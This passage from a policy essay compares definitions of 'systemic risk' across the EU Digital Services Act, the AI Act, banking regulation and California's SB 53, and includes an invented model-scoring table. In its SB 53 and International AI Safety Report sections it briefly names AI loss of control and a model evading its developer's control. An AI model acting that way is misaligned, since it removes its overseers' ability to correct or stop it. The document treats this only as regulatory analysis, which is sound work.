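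Palumbo's argument is stronger as a criticism of how the EU makes these decisions than as a prediction that the Court will strike down the two laws, because the Court could avoid a conflict with the treaties by adopting Husovec's reading. Palumbo would keep the duties but leave certain choices to the legislature, and accepts that legislation may be slow to adapt and open to political bias.

### Who has the power to define a risk?

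A new law would not end the disagreement about what to protect. Griffin (2025) argues in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management* that there is no neutral way to define or measure these risks, and that people with more money and better contacts have more influence over the result. Her example is children's mental health. Some campaigners worry about videos that promote narrow ideals of beauty, some politicians want to keep information about gay and transgender people from children, and others blame endless scrolling. All of them can say they are protecting minors under Article 34, although they want very different things.

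Platforms have the greatest influence because they write the first draft of the risk assessment. They can choose the risks that are cheapest to fix, or present something they already do as a safety measure. For instance, a company might claim to protect children with a tool it already uses to hide posts advertisers dislike. Outsiders also depend on the platforms' data, so they tend to adopt the platforms' metrics. When Meta and TikTok answer criticism with the number of items they have removed, the debate shifts to removals and away from how often people see the content that wasn't removed.

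Each platform also assesses only itself, so none has to assess the combined effect of different platforms' rules. Most large platforms ban sexually explicit or suggestive posts, and any one of them can reasonably say that the ban protects children. But Griffin points out that together these bans may leave sex workers and gay and transgender people, whose posts the rules often catch by mistake, with no large platform to use.

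Campaign groups can take part, but on unequal terms. Recital 90 of the DSA recommends consulting the groups most affected by the risks, which assumes that somebody has already decided what the risks are. Objections are also more effective when presented as technical evidence rather than as political disagreement, which favours groups that can pay for lawyers and data analysts.

Griffin argues that giving public officials more power would not solve the problem, because governments may want to suppress lawful speech. She describes how several platforms launched a shared tool for finding posts that might harm children, including posts that encourage self-harm, although the law would not generally require them to remove these. Governments and platforms may both prefer removing users' posts to redesigning feeds, because removal is cheaper for companies and lets officials show that they have acted.

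Events since Griffin's article have partly contradicted that expectation. The Commission's cases about addictive design concern how TikTok and Meta build their own products, not only what users post. But those cases have reached only preliminary findings, and the Commission has not challenged the advertising business model that she sees as the deeper problem.

Eder (2024), in *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work*, is more hopeful and describes the assessments as part of a "virtuous loop" for dealing with the social harms of content moderation. The case for optimism is that auditors, researchers and regulators can criticise each round of reports, and the next round can improve. The Commission's guidelines on minors may help. They are voluntary, but the Commission uses them as a benchmark when it judges whether platforms protect children well enough.

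### Why more research may not settle it

Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario doubt that research will eventually replace these struggles with an agreed account of each risk, and call the difficulty the "convergence problem". As Hacker and colleagues summarise it, different disciplines can legitimately model the same systemic risk in incompatible ways, and neither regulators nor platforms have a principled method for choosing between the models.

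Suppose three teams study whether a social network's ranking system damages civic discourse. Political scientists give 10,000 users a chronological feed for two months and find that these users' political opinions change no more than other users' do. Computer scientists find that the ranking system shows false political claims to 40% more people than a chronological feed would. Lawyers find that the network's efforts to limit those claims have cut the audience of small opposition parties by a third.

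All three teams may have done good work, but the political scientists would report little risk, the computer scientists would blame the ranking system and the lawyers would blame the safeguard. A larger experiment wouldn't settle this, because the teams are measuring different things and disagree about which matters most. Palumbo attributes the difficulty to the lack of a unified theory of systemic risk for society that would explain how events on a platform come to threaten something like democracy.

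The problem is smaller where people agree on the harm. Three teams testing the same phone charger may use different equipment, but they should agree on whether it catches fire. Griffin makes a similar comparison with pollution and nuclear safety, where politics also affects how officials define risks, but people broadly agree that cancer and reactor accidents are harms.

### Does finance escape the objection?

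Financial regulation protects something narrower than the DSA and the AI Act do. People may disagree about what caused a banking crisis, but they can usually tell when banks have stopped paying depositors or lending to businesses. Hacker and colleagues report the worry that the DSA and the AI Act have less democratic grounding than financial regulation, which relies on relatively explicit mandates and sets of indicators.

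But experts on finance don't agree either. ΔCoVaR and SRISK can rank different banks as the most systemically risky, and both rankings can be right. The Basel Committee got agreement by choosing its own indicators and applying them to everyone, not by discovering a correct measure. Palumbo also acknowledges that defining systemic risk in finance proved very complicated.

The Committee's choices are political by Palumbo's own test. No economic principle requires size and complexity to count for exactly 20% each, and the cap on substitutability favours banks that dominate payments and custody. A higher surcharge may protect taxpayers from the cost of a rescue but make loans more expensive, so officials who set it are weighing taxpayers' interests against borrowers'.

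Finance is in a better position mainly because it limits regulators' discretion where their powers are binding. The ESRB applies a very broad definition, but it can only issue warnings and recommendations. The surcharge on global banks is binding, but supervisors calculate it from published figures under rules that the EU's own legislators adopted. The DSA and the AI Act, by contrast, attach binding duties and large fines to broad notions of systemic risk. American regulators tried something similar when they designated MetLife under a broad test of financial stability, and a court overturned the decision.

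## What would a shared definition for general-purpose AI need?

From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess the systemic risks of ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (DSA), in addition to those of its models under the AI Act. A shared definition would give "systemic risk" one meaning wherever a general-purpose model is involved. It could leave the financial definition and the DSA's list of risks for platforms without AI unchanged.

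### Is a shared definition worth having?

Suppose ChatGPT sometimes gives dangerous advice about mixing medicines. In its DSA assessment, OpenAI might rate this risk "medium" on its own scale. In its AI Act assessment, it could conclude that the same risk isn't systemic because older models give the same bad advice. Both answers could be lawful, but nobody could compare them. With a shared definition, OpenAI would have to reach one conclusion and could give both supervisors the same evidence.

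A shared definition would save only a modest amount of work. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* notes that DSA duties such as giving researchers data do not correspond neatly to duties under the AI Act. OpenAI would still need a yearly independent audit under the DSA and adversarial testing under the AI Act.

One argument against a shared definition is that systemic risks differ too much between fields. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), a study of the damage that AI agents could do by interacting, argues that a systemic risk always depends on its domain. The links through which a financial system collapses probably exist nowhere else, while pandemics and computer viruses may be the only two that share their pattern. This is a good reason not to copy finance's measures of contagion, but a weaker reason against a common set of requirements, since a doctor and a network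 engineer can both describe how an infection spreads.

A new definition would also reduce legal certainty, because companies and courts would have to start interpreting the term again. The General Court explained what "systemic" means in the DSA only in 2025, and the appeals are still pending. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on models only since August 2026.

The third worry is that a term that covers everything doesn't help anyone set priorities. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, warn that classifying models by reach alone could burden more providers and draw attention away from the dangers of frontier models. Regulators would need experts on social bias as well as on weapons and cyberattacks. But this objection is mainly about how many companies have duties, and a law can decide that separately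 from how it defines the risk.

### Four criteria and four levels

The most developed proposal comes from Hacker and colleagues. They collected definitions from finance, nuclear safety, climate research and the study of complex systems, and drew four criteria from them:

- Scale and scope: the harm affects a large part of a system.
- Collective harm: the damage is more than the sum of what individuals suffer, for example when people stop trusting evidence in court.
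- Irreversibility: nobody can fully undo the harm.
- Complexity: the parts of the system are connected in ways that let failures cascade and make them hard to predict.

They also distinguish four levels at which such a risk can arise.

| Level | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many organisations depend on one model or platform | The same bias affects hiring, lending and content moderation |
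| Several models | Different models fail together | Trading models trained on similar data all sell at once |
| Model and platform | A platform spreads or amplifies what a model produces | Grok's sexualised images on X |
| Model and institution | A public body or bank builds a model into important decisions | Police software repeats past bias when it decides where to send patrols |

The levels are useful because current assessments miss some of them, such as failures that several developers' models share.

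The criteria are harder to apply because Hacker and colleagues don't set a minimum for any of them or explain how to treat a risk that meets only some. Suppose a model that runs the booking systems of 10,000 clinics stops working for a day. The failure is large and the clinics share an exposure, but they can rebook almost every patient within a week. One assessor might call the failure systemic because of its scale, and another might disagree because it is reversible.

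The criteria may also exclude too little. Hacker and colleagues tested them on large-scale discrimination, false statements and climate damage, and found that all three generally qualify. They reason that apologies and model updates cannot undo the effects of systematic exclusion. But the same is true of most serious harm to people, so an irreversibility criterion would rarely exclude anything. The criteria do exclude isolated mistakes, such as a chatbot giving the wrong date for someone's birthday.

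### Which system, and how does the harm spread?

A definition has to name the system at risk, as financial law does. The AI Act refers to "society as a whole", which includes every system and so gives an assessor no starting point. A list of systems, such as health care, elections, payments and energy supply, would be easier to apply but could omit some.

Definitions also differ on whether the harm must spread beyond the system where it began. Hacker and colleagues reproduce two examples. The physicist Dirk Helbing defines systemic risk by cascading failures in a network of connected components, while the risk researcher Ortwin Renn and his co-authors include effects on systems "outside of the system of origin". Helbing's definition would cover a faulty model update that spread from hospital to hospital and delayed operations for two days, but Renn's would seem to cover it only if the delays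 also disrupted something other than health care.

One compromise is to name a sector and a minimum level of damage. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) combines definitions from the Bank for International Settlements and the OECD. A risk counts if it could plausibly disrupt a sector or lead to what the OECD calls a serious AI incident or disaster. Risks that come from the structure of the market, such as dependence on a few providers, must meet stricter conditions. They must be able to impair all or part of a sector, with possible serious consequences for the real economy, and they must arise from the AI systems themselves.

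Whether a harm counts as systemic can depend on how it spreads. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. Misuse is when someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm, and malfunctions are when an AI system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways. Systemic risks arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy.

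In that sense, helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack is misuse, and loss of control fits the description of a malfunction. These are three of the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to treat as "systemic". The report acknowledges that its categories overlap, and it uses them to organise evidence, not to assign duties. But the two documents use "systemic" for nearly opposite lists of risks. The report sorts risks by how they arise, while the Code's four risks resemble each other more in how severe they could be.

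This choice affects which environmental harms count as systemic. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, found no established definition of systemic environmental risk and proposed its own: large-scale harm to the climate, fresh water and other natural systems that comes less from AI's direct use of resources than from its interactions with society and nature. If AI made deliveries so cheap that people ordered twice as much, the extra emissions could count. Data centres' electricity use would mostly fall outside the definition, although it is the main reason Hacker and colleagues call AI's environmental harm systemic.

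### Which harms count?

Researchers have a long list of candidates. In November 2024, before the Code of Practice existed, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez et al., 2024) reviewed the academic literature. A search of three databases for work that combined AI with phrases such as "systemic risk", "existential risk" and "societal impact" found 1,781 documents. Three researchers independently screened the 1,452 that were not duplicates, then checked 112 of them in more depth and kept 86.

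Uuk and colleagues identified 50 sources of systemic risk and 13 categories: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. The sources range from dependence on a few providers to races between developers. They adopted the AI Act's definition of systemic risk but took it to mean large-scale threats to whole societies or economies, and noted that finance uses the term differently.

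The review is a good record of what academics were worried about in 2024. It was a first, rapid version, and the team chose not to judge how plausible any of the risks were. Search terms as broad as "societal impact" were likely to produce a broad list. The list would not work as a legal definition because it mixes different kinds of things. "Warfare" is an area of harm, "irreversible change" is a property that many harms have, and "governance" refers to the difficulty of regulating AI, which is closer to a cause of harm.

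Uuk and colleagues found that systemic risks from AI are usually cumulative and resemble climate change more than a sudden accident, and a definition should allow for this. Suppose ten million voters ask a chatbot about the candidates, and a slight slant in its answers changes one vote in 200. That is 50,000 votes, enough to decide a close election, yet no single voter has suffered a harm worth complaining about. An assessment based on harm to individuals would miss this effect.

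California chose almost the opposite approach. Its 2025 law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, uses the term "catastrophic risk", which has a numerical threshold. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

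- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The figures are a policy choice. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill set the threshold at 100 people. A later analysis gives the final figure as 50.

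A numerical threshold for severity lets two companies compare their conclusions, which they can't do under the DSA or the Code. But "foreseeable and material" doesn't specify how probable the harm must be, so companies can still disagree about whether a risk qualifies. The single-incident rule also excludes cumulative harm. If an AI agent stole $200,000 from each of 10,000 people in unrelated frauds, the total would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. The slanted election and the biased hiring tool would not count either.

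SB 53 does set a better baseline than the AI Act for comparing models. It excludes information that people could find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Suppose 10 in 100 volunteers complete a dangerous laboratory task with ordinary sources, 58 with an older model and 60 with the newest. On the reading of the AI Act that Hacker and colleagues think prevails, the newest model's risk might not be specific to it, because the older one is almost as dangerous. SB 53 compares both models with ordinary sources, so both would give a great deal of extra help. A shared definition could adopt this baseline for dangerous information without adopting California's narrow list of harms.

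### Model, product, platform or institution?

The AI Act attaches systemic risk to a model, but a model can't be used without at least an interface. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes the Act's explanation that models need further components "to become AI systems". Many harms depend on those components. For example, the same model may be harmless as a spelling checker but dangerous as an agent that can send money.

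If the definition covers models rather than products, a developer can find a fault once for every product that contains its model. But the definition may exclude models it should cover. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses ESM3, a model that generates proteins. ESM3 meets many of the criteria that the AI Act associates with systemic risk, but it is unclear whether it is "general-purpose", because the Act's idea of generality seems to be based on human language. If ESM3 is not general-purpose, the systemic-risk duties don't apply to it, even if it could help someone design a toxin.

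The DSA applies to services, whose boundaries can also be hard to draw. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web but often answers without doing so. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messaging. They suggest OpenAI may still have to assess ordinary chat as one of the "related systems" that Article 34 mentions.

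Assessing a single unit will always miss something, as an assessment of the model alone misses how much a bank depends on it. A better approach is to define the risk by its effects and assign each part of the assessment to whoever can see that part. The developer would test the model, the platform would examine how its ranking spreads the output, and the bank or hospital would work out what happens if the model fails. Hacker and colleagues propose a similar "reciprocal risk analysis" for models inside platforms. The platform reassesses its existing risks in light of the AI, the AI's risks are reassessed in the context of the platform, and both assessments include risks that arise only from the combination. For Bing, Microsoft would have to examine how AI answers change what people find when they search, as well as how often the model makes mistakes.

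### Scoring two invented models

Regulators could make assessments comparable by scoring models the way the Basel Committee scores banks, with 100 points for each 1% of a sample total. The models, indicators and figures in this table are invented, and the scores are in brackets.

| Category | Possible indicator | Sample total | Frontier model | Older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Monthly users in the EU | 500 million | 20 million (400) | 75 million (1,500) |
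| Dependence | Hospitals, banks and utilities that use it for essential work | 20,000 | 400 (200) | 2,400 (1,200) |
| Substitutability | Business customers that would need over a month to replace it | 10,000 | 300 (300) | 900 (900) |
| Capability | Points in tests of dangerous skills | 500 | 90 (1,800) | 20 (400) |

If each category counts for 25%, the older model ranks first with a score of (1,500 + 1,200 + 900 + 400) ÷ 4 = 1,000, and the frontier model scores (400 + 200 + 300 + 1,800) ÷ 4 = 675.

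If capability counts for 70% and the other categories for 10% each, the frontier model scores 0.7 × 1,800 + 0.1 × (400 + 200 + 300) = 1,350, and the older one scores 0.7 × 400 + 0.1 × (1,500 + 1,200 + 900) = 640. The frontier model now ranks first only because the weights changed. With equal weights for the other three categories, the order switches when capability counts for about 39%.

Statistics can help with only part of this choice. The Joint Research Centre study on benchmarks weights them by how models' scores vary together, and the regulator would set the threshold by choosing a reference model. This method can combine several capability tests into one figure, but it can't determine how many users are as worrying as one dangerous capability.

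The bank method also works poorly for capability. Doubling a bank's lending doubles its exposure, but a model with twice as many points for capability isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. A model's score under this method would also fall if the regulator added more strong models to the sample.

A better design would set a separate threshold for each category. If 1,500 in any one category were enough, the frontier model would qualify through capability and the older one through reach. Röttger and colleagues give a good reason to separate capability from reach. Dangerous capabilities matter mostly through misuse, which could be catastrophic. Reach makes small biases matter in ordinary use, so its harms are probably less severe but almost certainly happening already. The two risks also need different tests and safeguards, so the company behind the older model could concentrate on bias and outages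 instead of weapons.

### What data do regulators lack?

A regulator could not fill in most of that table today. Röttger and colleagues say it is unclear how many companies give people access to general-purpose models, how many users each company has, and how many people use a given model across all these companies. Little of the public data covers the EU separately.

Public substitutes don't work well. Downloads, press coverage and search trends measure popularity, and closed models can't be downloaded. Surveys fail because people know they use ChatGPT but seldom know which version of which model answered them.

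The companies that run the services have much better figures. Röttger and colleagues propose that these companies report each month how many users sent more than a set number of requests to each model, and that the regulator add up the totals. Where people don't register, companies would count internet addresses, which is less accurate. A company that gives other businesses access through a programming interface may see one customer that has a million users, so those businesses would have to report too. Röttger and colleagues expect a reporting threshold in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies, while reach would count towards systemic risk only at millions of users. Reporting could begin some months before regulators set the final thresholds, because they need the data to set them sensibly.

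The proposal leaves open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand such reports. It also counts each model version separately, so a provider with 75 million users could spread them over five versions with 15 million each. The Commission could prevent this by applying its existing rule that models built on one large pre-training run count as the same model.

Dependence is harder to measure than reach. Röttger and colleagues exclude the use of models in infrastructure, health care and finance, where users can't be counted in the same way. A model that controls a water supply may have three users and affect two million people. Financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts, but these may list a software supplier without showing which model its product runs on.

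Data on danger is also immature. Another Joint Research Centre study in the same series, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes a "dual trigger" that combines capability and safety tests, but finds that safety benchmarks are still in development. More generally, *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds that the Commission has presented no specific method for calculating risk, from its 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines.

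Outside researchers can supply some of what is missing. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using the DSA's data access rules to investigate whether the AI summaries in Google Search take readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. Researchers will be able to make similar requests about ChatGPT, but not about products that use the same models and fall below the DSA's threshold.

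### Separating the risk from the duties

Hacker and colleagues want the AI Act to separate its definition of systemic risk from its definition of the models whose providers have duties. They would delete from Article 3(65) the reference to high-impact capabilities and the requirement of an impact on the Union market. Systemic risk would then mean, roughly, a risk from general-purpose models that could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that can spread at scale across the value chain. Until the law changes, they suggest using guidelines or a new recital to explain that effects on the market include effects on fundamental rights.

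The deletions need some care because they would remove the word "significant" along with the phrase about the market, so minor harms could qualify as long as they spread. The value chain condition would stay, but it doesn't clearly cover several developers' models failing together, which is one of the four levels that Hacker and colleagues identify. A definition that covers all four would also have to mention common exposures and interactions between models.

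A separate rule would then determine who has duties, perhaps based on training compute, benchmark results, release date or company size. This way, a small company's image model could count as posing a systemic risk without the company having to carry out an expensive assessment. Identifying a risk could be useful even if no one were responsible for it, because the AI Office could monitor it and propose a narrower rule, as the EU did when it banned "nudification" tools.

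California has gone only part of the way. Its safety-plan duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts their number at about five to eight. The definition of catastrophic risk also refers to frontier models, so under the law no other model can pose such a risk. In its findings, included in AGORA's copy of the law, the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose "significant catastrophic risk" in future and that this may require another law.

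Even with separation, the wider definition would add work for companies that already have duties. They would have to assess more risks, such as discrimination and false statements, and could not dismiss them on the grounds that older models pose them too. But these companies have the resources to do this, and they may already assess some of the same risks under the DSA.

### Updating and appeal

Separating the two rules also makes updating easier, because the description of the harm can stay the same for decades while the thresholds change with the technology. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must review the thresholds every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result. The department can only make recommendations, so any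 change to the thresholds is up to the legislature. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold itself, but it has no yearly deadline and has not changed the figure. A shared definition could require a yearly review, as California does, and let the reviewing body change the thresholds itself, as the Commission can.

The review will matter beyond California. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, says that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. It presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later rules, because acting too early may lock in bad policies and waiting may leave people unprotected.

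The definition also needs a rule for when a model leaves the category. When Roblox was designated under the DSA, it had about 46.6 million monthly users, just above the threshold of 45 million, so a small drop in users could take it below. The DSA avoids constant changes by ending a designation only after a full year under the threshold. For AI models, a similar rule based on use would be better than one based on whether the model is still at the frontier. The developer of an old model that hospitals still rely on would keep its duties until the hospitals stopped relying on it, even if better models had appeared.

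Published indicators would give companies something specific to challenge, just as Zalando disputed its user count. Only providers whose models the Commission has designated individually have an express right to ask for a reassessment every six months. Providers classified through training compute should have the same right. Outside groups, such as a hospital association or a consumer group, should also be able to ask the AI Office to examine a model that the thresholds missed and get a reasoned answer.
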